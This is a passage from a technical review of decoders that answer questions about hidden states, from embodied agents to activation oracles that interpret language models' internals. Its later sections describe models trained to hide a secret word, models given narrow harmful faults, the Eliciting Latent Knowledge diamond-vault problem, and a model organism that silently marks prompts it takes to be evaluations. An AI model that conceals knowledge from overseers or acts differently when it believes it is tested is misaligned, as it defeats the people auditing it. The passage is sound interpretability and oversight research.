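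Mutual information treats a picture-like record of a bed and a clear label as equivalent if both identify the bed, even if one is harder to decode. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) give encryption as an example in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. An encrypted message has the same mutual information with its subject as the plain text, because unlimited computation could decrypt it, but a reader without the key can use only the plain text.

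They therefore define information relative to a set $\mathcal{V}$ of functions that the observer can compute. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, extended the definition to information beyond a baseline. With the question $q$ as the baseline, it becomes

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(h \to Z \mid q) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \mid q) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \mid q, h)$$

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \mid q, h) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[q, h](Z)\big]$$

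The second line is the lowest average loss that any decoder in $\mathcal{V}$ can reach given both the question and the state, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \mid q)$ is the same quantity given the question alone. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every function, the difference between the two is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller set, computation can create usable information, as decryption does. "Usable" means that the decoder can use the information, whether or not the agent's actions depend on it.

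Usable information makes the 2020 comparison with the question-only agent more exact and expresses it in bits instead of percentage points. It also helps interpret the depth test, where each number of steps defines a different set of decoders. Reporting it for linear probes, then for 1-step and 12-step decoders, would show how much computation a decoder needs to get answers from SimCore's state. Adding decoders to a set cannot raise the lowest loss the set can reach given the question and the state. So if decoders with more than 12 steps could imitate the 12-step one, their lower accuracy would suggest that training had not found the best of them.

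Das and colleagues used none of these four remedies. Their safeguards were the question-only baseline, the comparison of depths and the withheld combinations.

### What 72% accuracy means in bits

The 2020 paper reports accuracy but not the decoder's loss on new rooms. It is still possible to calculate a minimum amount of information from accuracy alone, using Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory. The calculation below does not appear in the paper. For $K$ equally likely answers and an error rate $\varepsilon$,

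$$I(Z; h \mid q) \ \geq\ \log_2 K - H_b(\varepsilon) - \varepsilon \log_2 (K-1)$$

where $H_b(\varepsilon) = -\varepsilon \log_2 \varepsilon - (1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$ is the uncertainty about whether the decoder's answer is right. The last term allows for the worst case, in which a wrong answer gives no hint about which of the other $K-1$ answers is correct.

With 50 object types, the answer to a shape question contains $\log_2 50 \approx 5.64$ bits. SimCore's error rate is 0.28, so $H_b \approx 0.86$ and the last term is $0.28 \times \log_2 49 \approx 1.57$. The state must therefore hold at least $5.64 - 0.86 - 1.57 \approx 3.2$ bits about the object's shape. The same calculation gives the following minimums for the other agents.

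| Agent | Accuracy on shape | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 4% | 0.01 bits |
| CPC\|A | 6% | 0.04 bits |
| SimCore | 72% | 3.2 bits |
| No SG | 96% | 5.2 bits |

The calculation assumes that all 50 types are equally likely whatever colour the question mentions, which matches the description of the environment. The question-only decoder scored 4% rather than the expected 2%, which may be noise, but a real imbalance in the types would lower the figures somewhat. The calculation also assumes that the measured accuracies would hold over many new rooms. Varying SimCore's score by its margin of 3 points either way gives 3.0 to 3.4 bits.

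SimCore's true figure could be well above 3.2 bits. If the decoder often confuses a chair with an armchair but never with a bus, even its mistakes reflect information about the shape. The decoder's cross-entropy on new rooms would capture this and could give a tighter bound, if its probabilities were well calibrated. In *Cosine Misleads*, some probes beat a random-label control by more than 25 percentage points but were so overconfident when wrong that their cross-entropy gave a lower bound of zero.

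The LSTM agent's 0.01 bits is likewise only a minimum. Suppose a state contains two numbers from 0 to 49. The first is random, and the second is the first plus the object's type number, wrapping around to 0 after 49. Neither number alone gives any information about the object, but subtracting the first from the second identifies its type exactly. A decoder that never learned to subtract them would score 2%, even though the state held all 5.64 bits.

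## Pretrained language models as the answering decoder, 2023–2025

Das and colleagues' 2020 decoder had to learn from the same examples both what the questions meant and how the agent's internal state encoded the room. A pretrained language model can already handle questions worded in many ways and give answers longer than one word. A researcher then only has to train a small network to connect the model to the agent.

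A language model converts each token (a word or part of a word) into an embedding vector and uses these vectors for all further computation. A small network can also turn an agent's state into a few vectors of the same length, which the language model processes as if they were the first words of its input. Researchers call such vectors prefix tokens or soft prompts.

### Exploring a house and answering twice

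*EXCALIBUR* (Zhu, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to agents in simulated houses. An agent first explores an unfamiliar house for 2,500 steps without knowing the questions, then answers 20 of them, such as "is there a silver spoon heavier than the egg?" It then re-enters the house with the questions, for as many steps as it needs, and answers them again.

The houses have between one and ten rooms and come from ProcTHOR, a program that generates virtual homes. The agent has a robotic arm that can open fridges and drawers and grasp objects with a chosen force, so it can find out what they weigh. About 31% of the questions involve comparing weights. Every cup in the original simulator weighed the same, so Zhu and colleagues multiplied the weight of each portable object by a random factor between 0.5 and 1.5. They also discarded questions whose answers were very unbalanced across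 houses. Of the remaining questions, 79% are yes-or-no.

A single score combines the two rounds of answers:

$$\text{ExQA} = \text{Acc}_{\text{exp}} + (\text{Acc}_{\text{ref}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{exp}})\, e^{-k T_3}$$

$\text{Acc}_{\text{exp}}$ is the accuracy after free exploration, $\text{Acc}_{\text{ref}}$ is the accuracy after the second visit, and $T_3$ is the number of steps in that visit. The score equals $\text{Acc}_{\text{ref}}$ when $k = 0$ and approaches $\text{Acc}_{\text{exp}}$ as $k$ becomes very large. Zhu and colleagues chose $k$ to favour the human participants' balance of speed and accuracy. The human averages imply a $k$ of about 0.0005, at which a second visit of about 1,400 steps halves the credit for any improvement in accuracy.

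### How the state becomes a prefix

The agent's core is a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a recurrent network simpler than the LSTM. At each step, it receives the agent's last action and features of the camera image from a pretrained vision network. Zhu and colleagues call its output vector $h_t$ a belief state, although it may not hold everything useful for predicting what the agent will see.

A network $f_\theta$ with two hidden layers, the prefix generator, converts $h_t$ into prefix tokens. These go in front of the embedded question $E(q)$, and the combined sequence enters T5, a pretrained language model with an encoder that reads text and a decoder that writes it. T5's weights stay frozen. The loss is

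$$L_{\text{QA}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{(q,a) \in Q} \log p_{\text{T5}}\big(a \mid [\,f_\theta(h_t),\ E(q)\,]\big)$$

where $Q$ is the episode's set of questions $q$ with their correct answers $a$. The loss covers every time step, including early ones at which the agent has seen almost nothing and the best available answer is a guess.

The 2020 decoder copied the agent's state into its own LSTM, so the two networks needed matching shapes. A prefix generator can accept a state of any size. Answers can also be longer, such as "green and yellow" for a two-coloured object. But the questions still come from 11 families of templates, so the benchmark does not test whether T5 could answer questions worded in other ways.

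A pretrained model also has general knowledge about households, which makes a question-only baseline more important. If T5 answers that a table is made of wood, that is weak evidence that the agent saw the table.

### Agents and people on the same houses

Zhu and colleagues trained three agents. One earned a novelty reward for seeing new objects and covering new floor area, another earned one when its answers became correct, and the third earned both. The table gives accuracies in percent. ProcTHOR's test houses are computer-generated, while ArchitecTHOR is a set of nine houses designed by people. Human participants took the test only in ArchitecTHOR, using virtual reality headsets.

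| | ProcTHOR, first answers | ArchitecTHOR, first answers | ArchitecTHOR, second answers | ArchitecTHOR, ExQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random plausible answer | 41.7 | 39.1 | 39.1 | 39.1 |
| Language only | 53.5 | 49.2 | 49.2 | 49.2 |
| Novelty reward | 54.2 | 49.9 | 54.5 | 54.1 |
| Answer reward | 58.5 | 52.4 | 56.0 | 55.7 |
| Both rewards | 58.7 | 53.5 | 56.3 | 55.9 |
| People, from memory | – | 63.6 | 87.1 | 79.4 |
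| People, with a video replay | – | 81.3 | 94.3 | 90.1 |

The language-only model, which received only the question text, beat random answers by almost 12 points on ProcTHOR, so filtering had not removed all the regularities in the questions. The best agent scored only 5.2 points higher than this model, which is 11% of the possible improvement.

In the first round on ArchitecTHOR, people answering from memory scored 10.1 points higher than the best agent. Their accuracy rose another 17.7 points when they watched a video of their own exploration while answering, so the answers to many of the questions they had missed had been in view. On the second visit, people took about 760 steps on average and gained 23.5 points without the video, while the agents took 126 to 212 steps and gained 3 to 5 points.

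Zhu and colleagues conclude that people explore well but forget, while agents remember well but explore poorly. The replay result directly supports the claim about people. Accuracy alone can't distinguish the possible causes of an agent's wrong answers. The agent may never have opened the fridge, its GRU may have lost what was inside, or the prefix generator may have failed to convey it to T5. No agent had an equivalent of the replay, such as a decoder with access to all the recorded frames.

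### Whether the answers trained the agent

These accuracies can be interpreted like those of a 2020 probe only if training on the answers did not shape the agent's state. The paper is ambiguous about this. It gives the training loss as the unweighted sum of the reinforcement learning loss and $L_{\text{QA}}$ and mentions no stop-gradient, which suggests that the answer loss reached the GRU. A later sentence describes the cross-entropy loss as "used for optimizing the prefix generator", which could mean that only the prefix generator learned from it.

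Freezing T5 does not settle the matter, because a frozen network keeps its weights fixed but still passes gradients back to its inputs. With $P_t = f_\theta(h_t)$ for the prefix, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{QA}}}{\partial h_t} = \left(\frac{\partial P_t}{\partial h_t}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial L_{\text{QA}}}{\partial P_t}$$

The prefix generator cannot learn without the last factor, so the gradient must pass through T5 to the prefix. It then continues into $h_t$ and the GRU's weights unless the program blocks it.

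For two of the three agents, even a block would not have been enough. The answer reward at each step is the change in the share of questions answered correctly. Over an episode the changes add up to a simple difference:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t^{\text{QA}} = \text{accuracy at step } T - \text{accuracy at step } 0$$

Reinforcement learning therefore trained these agents to end the exploration phase in a state from which T5 answers well. They are more like the No SG agent of 2020, whose core learned from the decoder's errors, than like an agent whose training is unaffected by the questions. The second-round answers are even less like those of a probe, because the GRU also receives T5's encoding of the questions once the second visit begins.

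Only the novelty agent might have been probed in the 2020 sense, and its 54.2% has two possible interpretations. If training on the questions was blocked from changing the GRU, T5 could get almost nothing from a state shaped by exploration rewards. If there was no block, the agent was trained directly to answer and still did little better than the language-only model, which would suggest that its exploration didn't help or that the questions were very hard. The 0.7-point margin over the language-only model could also be noise, since sampling error alone would be about half a point when comparing two models on 20 questions in each of the 1,000 ProcTHOR test houses.

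The plain LSTM agent in the 2020 experiment, which also learned from an exploration reward, performed similarly. Its overall accuracy was 2 points above the question-only baseline, about 3% of the possible improvement, compared with 1.5% for the novelty agent. Both results are consistent with the idea that rewarding an agent for visiting or seeing objects does little to make it store their properties in a decodable form.

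The second result does not replicate the first, however. The 2020 agents had visited every object in their single room. The novelty agent had a whole house to cover and received no reward for lifting objects, which it would have to do to compare their weights. It also used pretrained vision. None of the benchmark's three agents had a predictive loss, so the benchmark cannot show whether a loss like SimCore's would have helped.

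### A video model that learned without language

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) presents a Meta model of the same name, trained on more than a million hours of internet video without any text. The model took no actions during this training, so it is not an embodied agent. It is relevant because it learned only by predicting parts of videos, without generating pixels. After this training, researchers connected it to a language model.

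The training procedure divides a video into small blocks and hides some of them. An encoder $E_\theta$ turns the visible part $x$ into vectors, and a predictor $P_\phi$ uses them to estimate the vectors for the hidden blocks:

$$\min_{\theta,\,\phi,\,\Delta_y}\ \big\| P_\phi(\Delta_y,\, E_\theta(x)) - \mathrm{sg}\big[E_{\bar\theta}(y)\big] \big\|_1$$

Here $y$ is the video in which the procedure hid the blocks, and $\Delta_y$ marks their positions. The target comes from a second encoder whose weights $\bar\theta$ are a slowly moving average of the first encoder's weights. Unlike in a probe, the stop-gradient here is meant, together with the moving average, to prevent collapse, in which the encoder would make prediction trivial by giving every video the same vectors.

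In their question-answering experiments, Assran and colleagues used a small network called a projector to convert the encoder's output into vectors that a language model can process alongside the question, the same principle as the prefix tokens. Zhu and colleagues trained only the prefix generator, but in all their controlled runs Assran and colleagues also trained all seven billion parameters of the language model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, on 18 million pairs of text with images or videos.

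#### The runs with a frozen encoder

One set of runs kept the encoder frozen, so training on the answers could not change it, just as with a stop-gradient. Assran and colleagues note that freezing gives a cleaner measure of the quality of the visual features. They used the same language model and training data to compare V-JEPA 2 with three image encoders, which processed each frame separately. Two of the image encoders had learned from captioned images, while the third, DINOv2, had learned without language, as V-JEPA 2 had.

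| Frozen encoder | Average of seven tests | PerceptionTest | MVP | TemporalBench | TVBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 45.7 | 67.1 | 22.4 | 26.8 | 47.6 |
| SigLIP2 | 48.1 | 72.4 | 26.2 | 25.7 | 48.7 |
| Perception Encoder | 49.1 | 72.3 | 26.7 | 27.5 | 51.6 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 52.3 | 72.0 | 31.1 | 33.3 | 55.9 |

V-JEPA 2 had the highest score on every test except PerceptionTest, where it was slightly behind the two encoders trained with captions. Its lead was largest on tests about how events unfold over time. Because the language model and its training were the same in each run, the differences in score should come mainly from the encoders. So a language model can learn to answer questions from an encoder's representations even if the encoder was trained without captions.

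The absolute scores are harder to interpret because the comparison included no model that received only the text of the questions. MVP partly makes up for this by pairing nearly identical videos that have different correct answers and giving credit only when a model is right about both. If each question has two options, guessing earns 25%, so V-JEPA 2's 31.1% is a modest result. The comparison also lacked an untrained encoder, which would have shown how much a large language model can learn to extract from arbitrary features of a video.

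In other runs, training also changed the encoder. With the same encoder size and image resolution, the average rose from 52.3 to 54.4 and the PerceptionTest score from 72.0 to 77.7. The best-known figure, 84.0 on PerceptionTest, comes from a still larger run with a different language model, Llama 3.1 8B, and 88.5 million training samples. It is unclear from the description of that run whether the encoder stayed frozen, so the figure can't be taken as a measure of what V-JEPA 2 had learned from prediction alone.

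These tests also require little memory. In the frozen comparison, the language model received 8,192 vectors covering 128 frames of the video, whereas the 2020 decoder had to answer from the 1,024 numbers left at the end of a 900-step episode. V-JEPA 2's scores measure what the encoder can recognise when the full clip is available, not what it would retain about a room once the room was out of view.

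#### Are pixels necessary?

V-JEPA 2 is evidence that a model does not always have to generate pixels to learn about objects. It predicts learned embeddings, and a language model can answer questions from its frozen output. The 2020 experiment could be taken to suggest otherwise, because questions about shapes could be answered from the state of SimCore, which generated pixels, but not from the state of CPC|A, which predicted learned embeddings. The V-JEPA 2 experiments did not include an encoder trained to generate pixels, so they can't show which objective would do better on the same data.

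Assran and colleagues argue that not predicting pixels is an advantage. A generative loss penalises errors in unpredictable details, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree, while V-JEPA 2's encoder can leave such details out. A model trained this way could also lose information that someone later asks about. *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes this kind of training as learning which parts of the future are "predictable and relevant", but the loss contains no term for relevance.

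V-JEPA 2 also differs from CPC|A in two ways that might explain why it retained information about objects. It has to predict a separate vector for each hidden block of the picture, so it needs information about what is there. CPC|A only had to recognise one vector for a whole frame, which it may have been able to do from the agent's position alone. V-JEPA 2 also learned from far more varied scenes. None of the experiments isolates the effect of either difference.

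Predicting embeddings can still fail in the way CPC|A may have. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026) examines models from the same family as V-JEPA 2 in scenes where an agent pushes objects and most of the image stays unchanged. An encoder could discard the objects and the pusher and still satisfy the prediction objective. Adding an inverse-dynamics loss, which requires the model to infer the action that led from one state to the next, made the representation usable for planning again. Control experiments traced the improvement to the gradient this loss sent into the encoder. As in Guo and colleagues' teleport experiment, the model kept track of objects once its training objective depended on them.

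### Language decoders on frozen world models

A world model is a network that predicts how an environment will change, often in response to an agent's actions. V-JEPA 2 has a world-model version, V-JEPA 2-AC, which learned from less than 62 hours of robot video to predict the effects of a robot arm's movements. The question-answering experiments used only V-JEPA 2's encoder, so the language model answered questions about videos it was given rather than about predicted futures.

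A different test of V-JEPA 2 did probe its predictions, though without a language model. Assran and colleagues trained a classifier to name the action a person in a kitchen would begin one second later. The classifier achieved most of its accuracy from the encoder's representation of the past alone. Adding the predicted future improved accuracy slightly, while using only the predicted future made it much lower.

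In many systems that combine world models with language, the language shapes the world model. *Learning to Model the World with Language* (2023) compresses camera images and words into a shared representation and trains the model to reconstruct both. Any words decoded from its state are there because the state was trained to contain them. *Grounded World Model* (2026) freezes its vision encoder, but the encoder comes from a system already trained to match videos with text. A fixed readout converts both a predicted future and a written goal into vectors, and the planner prefers actions whose predicted future is closest to the goal. This method can rank futures by how well they fit a sentence, but it does not answer questions.

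*The Mouth Is Not the Brain* (2026) comes closest to a probe in design. It connects GPT-2, an early language model, to a separate world model and freezes both. Training changes only an adapter between them, which turns the world model's state into soft prompts from which GPT-2 writes text. GPT-2 never receives the original data, so any difference in content between two outputs should come from the world model's state. But the experiment generates reviews from tables and involves no agent, camera or questions.

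Freezing both networks also doesn't guarantee that every statement in the output comes from the state. GPT-2 can add details that are common in reviews, and the adapter can learn what typical reviews say from its training examples. To test an embodied agent this way, one would also need to give the adapter the state from a different room and check that the answers change to match that room.

Other work converts a frozen model's representations into symbols or images rather than language. *Probing the Latent World* (2026) converts the output of a frozen V-JEPA 2 encoder into discrete symbols that a language model could eventually interpret, but its experiments test only whether the symbols capture structure in that output. *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (2026) trains a decoder to reconstruct the camera image from a frozen world model's state. A researcher can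 then inspect the whole scene without choosing a question first, but checking a reconstruction by eye for the right object gives no accuracy score to compare between agents.

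## Language models that answer questions about other models' activations, 2024–2026

Since 2024, researchers have questioned language models in much the same way as Das and colleagues questioned their agents. A decoder answers questions about the activations of the model under inspection, called the target model. The decoder is usually a copy of the target with extra training. The questions concern things that the target's output may not reveal, such as the role it is about to play or a word it has been trained not to reveal.

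Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) named the task in *LatentQA*. They cite visual question answering, in which a model answers free-form questions about an image, as their inspiration. The version published in 2026 calls their decoder a more expressive probe. The developers' blog post about *Activation Oracles*, a later project with a wider range of questions, credits Pan's team with the original idea. Both projects' designs resemble that of the 2020 experiment, but neither paper cites it or suggests that it led to the later work.

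### LatentQA

Most language models are transformers, which keep a vector for each input token and update these vectors layer by layer. Each update can draw on the vectors of earlier tokens, so a late token's vector may hold information about much earlier text.

Pan and colleagues built each training example from an instruction, an ordinary request, a reply, and questions about the qualities of the reply. In one example, the instruction is to imagine being a pirate and the request is "What color is the sky?" The decoder is asked how the assistant will speak, and the correct answer is "Like a pirate". OpenAI's o1-preview model wrote the material. The dataset has 16,732 examples, of which 4,670 give the target model a goal, 3,359 give it a persona and 8,703 give it information to extract.

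The target, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, reads the text. The program records the target's vectors at layer 15, near the middle of the network, and inserts them into the decoder at layer 0, in front of the question. Pan and colleagues chose these layers after trying several combinations. They suggest that middle layers hold the richest information about meaning, and that inserting the vectors early gives the decoder the most layers to process them. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss on the answer, as it did for the 2020 decoder.

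If the decoder received the vectors for the words "imagine you are a pirate", it could succeed by recovering those words. In part of the training data, the program therefore leaves out the instruction's vectors and passes on only those for the request. The decoder must then rely on whatever information about the pirate persona the target model carried forward into the request's vectors, much as an agent facing a wall must rely on memory to report the colour of a chair.

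Pan and colleagues also use the same decoder to change the target. They choose a question and the answer they want, compute the decoder's loss on that answer, and use the gradient to update the target's weights. This makes the target more likely to produce activations from which the decoder gives that answer. The stop-gradient prevented this effect in 2020, but Pan and colleagues use it deliberately to control what a model does.

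Pan and colleagues ran two tests of how well the decoder read the target's activations. In the first, the target processed a phrase like "players such as LeBron James", and the decoder had to name the player's sport. Its accuracy was 38.2 percentage points higher on average than that of earlier methods that used an untrained copy of the target, and 32.2 points higher than that of linear probes. In the second, an instruction hidden from the user (a system prompt) assigned the target a persona, and the decoder had to answer questions about that persona using only the activations for the user's message. It scored 10.8 points higher than GPT-4, which could read both the message and the target's reply.

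The system-prompt test is more informative than the other, because its text often leaves the answer open. In one example, the reply mentions a codebreaker, which could fit either Alan Turing or Claude Shannon, and the decoder correctly reported one of Shannon's discoveries. In the other test, anyone who knows who LeBron James is can name his sport. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists generalisation among LatentQA's technical challenges, since a decoder may have learned a mapping that holds only for activations like those it was trained on.

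### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, tried to train a decoder that works on questions and activations very different from its training examples. They call such a decoder an activation oracle. For three openly available target models, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, they trained a low-rank adapter (a small set of added weights) on a copy of the target and kept the original weights fixed. They switched the adapter off whenever the target processed its text, so the activations always came from the unmodified target and training on the questions could not change the information in them.

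The oracle's prompt begins with the number of the layer from which the activations come. It continues with one placeholder, a question mark, for each recorded vector, and ends with the question. After the oracle's second layer has processed this prompt, the program adds the recorded vector $v_i$ to the oracle's own vector $h_i$ at the matching placeholder:

$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert\, \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

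The fraction keeps the direction of $v_i$ and sets its length to 1, and the factor in front scales it to the length of $h_i$, the vector already there. Activations from different layers vary greatly in length, and this step brings them all to a scale that the oracle can handle. Karvonen and colleagues first tried replacing $h_i$ with the recorded vector, as in LatentQA, but switched to addition because the vectors in the placeholder positions at the second layer grew about 100,000-fold during training.

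The training set has about a million examples of three kinds:

- 64,000 examples come from Pan and colleagues' questions about instructions and personas.
- 336,000 are yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review is positive or a statement is true.
- 600,000 ask the oracle to predict the words just before or just after the tokens whose activations it received.

The last kind needs no human labels, because the neighbouring text supplies the answer. Half of its examples provide a single vector, and the others provide several consecutive ones. The vectors come from a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the target's layers. Training an oracle for an 8-billion-parameter model took about 10 hours on one GPU.

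#### Tests on hidden knowledge

Karvonen and colleagues evaluated the oracles mainly on models trained to conceal information. In the Taboo test, the targets were 20 copies of Gemma-2-9B that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without ever writing it. The tester demanded the word, the target replied without revealing it, and the oracle used the target's activations to answer the question "What is the secret word in this text?" It was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best existing method that used the target's activations. The oracle had not received activations from any of these retrained models before the test.

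In a second test, the target received an encoded instruction and followed it without revealing it. The oracle recovered the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best other method that used activations. This is weaker evidence that the oracle read the target's decoded version of the instruction, because the encoded text was in the prompt and the oracle could in principle have recovered that text from the activations and decoded it itself.

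A third test used models retrained to have a narrow fault, such as a habit of giving risky financial advice. The oracle received the retrained model's activations minus the original model's. Another language model used the oracle's descriptions to guess what the retraining had been about. It scored about 2 out of 5, the score for identifying the topic, and did equally well with an existing method that required tuning for each task. Higher scores required recognising that the advice was unsafe, but only one of the six models misbehaved noticeably outside its topic, so there may have been little more to find.

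More varied training data generally improved results. The full mixture of data gave the best result in ten of the twelve combinations of model and test. To separate the effect of variety from that of quantity, Karvonen and colleagues compared two oracles trained on 400,000 examples each. The oracle whose training included the word-prediction task did better on most measures, even though its training data had fewer questions with labelled answers.

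Accuracy also depended on which vectors the oracle received. The score of an oracle trained only on Pan and colleagues' questions rose from 4.4% to 21.6% on the Taboo test when it received one well-chosen vector instead of the vectors for the whole prompt. That gain is as large as the gap between the full oracle and the best rival method. Karvonen and colleagues point out that the best position to take a vector from may be hard to find in a real audit, where the answers aren't known.

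### The target's knowledge or the decoder's

A decoder that is itself a language model can answer correctly without learning anything from the target beyond what is in the text. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) compared a trained LatentQA decoder with an ordinary copy of the same model, which received the original text and the question but no activations. With Llama 3.1, both averaged 64% accuracy across six categories of question, such as the currency of a country or the sport of an athlete. With Ministral, the decoder averaged 61% and the text-only model 68%.

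Li and colleagues then showed how the decoder might succeed. They trained another network on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from its activations. An ordinary model given the reconstructed text and the question again scored 64% on average. The activations evidently preserve enough of the input for a decoder to recover the name "LeBron James" and answer from its own knowledge of basketball. The decoder may not work that way, but the test cannot rule it out.

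To separate the two sources of knowledge, Li and colleagues invented people, each with a home country and five preferences, such as a favourite food, and trained the target on their biographies. The target then processed a text that named one of these people, and the decoder answered questions about that person. In one version, the facts matched what one might expect from the names. In another, they shuffled the facts among the names, and in a third, the names and facts were pure fantasy. The table gives the decoder's accuracy, averaged over the six attributes.

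| Persona facts in the target's training | Persona facts in the decoder's training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Facts that fit the names | None | 33% |
| Shuffled facts | None | 4% |
| Fantasy facts | None | 0% |
| Fantasy facts | The same fantasy facts | 24% |
| None | Fantasy facts | 27% |

The decoder did well only when it could guess the facts from the names or had been trained on them. When the facts were shuffled, its answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones the target had learned. In the last row, the target had never learned the facts, yet the decoder did as well as in the row above. It must have picked up the person's name from the activations and supplied the facts itself.

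Li and colleagues say that a faithful decoder should have scored zero in that last case. This is a little too strict, because each attribute had at most ten possible values in the last two experiments, so a decoder that had learned the values would get some answers right by chance. The 24% is also close to the 25% that a linear probe averaged on the same attributes, so these facts may be hard to extract from the target's activations by any method.

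Karvonen and colleagues repeated the shuffled version with their own set of 100 invented people. An untrained copy of the target scored about 5%, the full oracle about 14%, and an oracle based on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 scored 35%. The oracles had not been trained on the facts, so they appear to have read something that the target had learned. But a trained oracle may also be better than an untrained model at guessing common favourites. Testing the oracle on the original target's activations for the same names would show how much of the 14% comes from guessing, because the original target had never learned the facts.

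The criticism is weaker when the target is an embodied agent. When the target is a language model, the researcher already has the input text and learns nothing new from a decoder that merely recovers it. Li and colleagues write that such a test can show only whether the target has discarded information about its input. Das and colleagues ran their experiment to find out whether their agent had kept such information. Their decoder also had no general knowledge from pretraining that it could use to fill gaps.

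### Confidence and blind spots

Activation oracles often give answers that are little more than guesses, because their training does not teach them to express uncertainty. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested whether some other signal could show which answers to trust. A confidence score is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of answers given with 80% confidence are correct.

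Each of four oracles was tested on 6,000 samples of the secret-word task, covering 20 words, 100 prompts for the target and 3 wordings of the question. Accuracy ranged from 17% to 65%. Asking the oracle to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 was useless for telling correct answers from incorrect ones. In one pair of samples, the oracle gave 100% confidence for both a correct and an incorrect answer. For the largest Qwen model, the average confidence rating was higher when the answer was wrong.

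It worked much better to ask the same question twenty times with some randomness and use the share of the most common answer as the confidence. In the pair of samples just mentioned, this gave 75% for the correct answer and 10% for the incorrect one. The best method of all required a list of possible answers. From the activations $H$ and the question $q$, the program computes the probability that the oracle would give each candidate word $w$, then divides it by the total for all 20:

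$$c(w) = \frac{p(w \mid H, q)}{\sum_{w'} p(w' \mid H, q)}$$

This separated correct from incorrect answers better than any other method and raised accuracy for every oracle, more than doubling it in one case. When an oracle writes freely, generic words such as "secret" take up probability that would otherwise go to the hidden word. An activation oracle's freedom to give any answer is therefore a disadvantage compared with the 2020 decoder's fixed vocabulary when the possible answers are already known.

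An oracle can also fail on one particular answer while doing well on others. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained versions of Qwen3-8B to each use one of five secret words without disclosing it, then trained a separate oracle on each version's activations.

The opposite happened. For targets that gave hints and were retrained only on the secret-word game, an oracle trained on the original model named the word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on targets with a different secret word did so 71% of the time, and oracles trained on a target with the same word only 35%. Counting close associations as correct raised the figures to 99%, 86% and 51%. Among targets trained to refuse, all the oracles did worse and the differences between them were smaller.

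Linear probes could still decode the secret word from inside the oracle that failed to name it. Bersia and Gaintseva traced the failure to the later stages, where the oracle turns this information into an answer, but they do not settle why it happens. The word may have been present in nearly all the activations during training without ever being the answer to a question, which would teach an oracle to ignore it. The oracle could also have inherited the target's training never to say the word if it was a copy of the target, but the paper describes it as a copy of the target in one place and as a copy of the shared original model in another.

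An oracle's failure to report something, like a probe's failure to detect it, is poor evidence that the target model does not represent it. An oracle can also fail because of the layer its activations come from. One of Torrielli and colleagues' oracles was 41% accurate with activations from three quarters of the way through the target model, but 6% accurate with activations from the middle.

### Answers that nobody can check

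The researchers knew the secret word in all these tests. But an oracle is meant to answer questions that people cannot answer themselves, and success on known answers may not carry over to those questions. Christiano, Cotra and Xu describe this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), using the example of a vault that contains a diamond. An AI system that protects the vault predicts what the security cameras will show after any series of actions. A second network, the reporter, takes that system's activations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People train the reporter on cases where they can tell the answer from the footage.

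Two different reporters would pass this training. A direct translator reports what the predictor represents about the diamond, while a human simulator reports what a person watching the footage would believe. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. The predictor may well represent the theft, because it has to track the thief's actions to predict the footage. The translator would answer that the diamond is gone, but the simulator would answer that it is still there, because a person watching would think so.

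If $D$ is a set of training cases in which people always judge correctly, the two reporters give the same answers throughout, so their losses are equal:

$$L_D(R_{\text{translator}}) = L_D(R_{\text{simulator}})$$

Adding more examples of the same kind does not favor one reporter over the other, so the one that training produces depends on which is easier to learn. The simulator may be easier if the predictor's representation of the world is hard to translate into human terms.

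The training data for activation oracles has the same problem. The label for "Is this statement true?" comes from a human-compiled dataset. If the target represents a false statement as true, training still rewards the oracle for answering "no", which matches the facts but not what the target represents. LatentQA's labels likewise describe what the instruction called for, and there is no independent record of what the target represented.

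*Natural language autoencoders*, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, offer a check that needs no labelled answers. As Bersia and Gaintseva describe the method, one network turns an activation into an English description, and a second network turns the description back into an activation. If the reconstruction is close to the original, the description must carry much of the original's information. But the description may still mislead a human reader, because the two networks could in principle encode information in the choice of phrasing rather than in the ordinary meaning of the words.

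Another approach is to build a target model that produces its own labels. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained a model to put the sign § in its reply whenever it took a prompt to be a test, without mentioning this in its reasoning. They tried to predict the sign from activations recorded before it appeared. One method was to ask an activation oracle whether the model believed it was in an evaluation or in deployment. No method consistently beat chance. The sign may be an imperfect record of what the model represented, and the researchers had fitted every method to the original model, before it learned to use the sign. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about an oracle's answer to this kind of question when there is no label to check it against.

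A simulator records the true colour of every object, including objects that no observer can see, so Das and colleagues could train and test their decoder on answers that did not depend on anyone's judgment. If a decoder learned to report what a person watching the camera feed would believe, it would lose accuracy wherever that belief was wrong.

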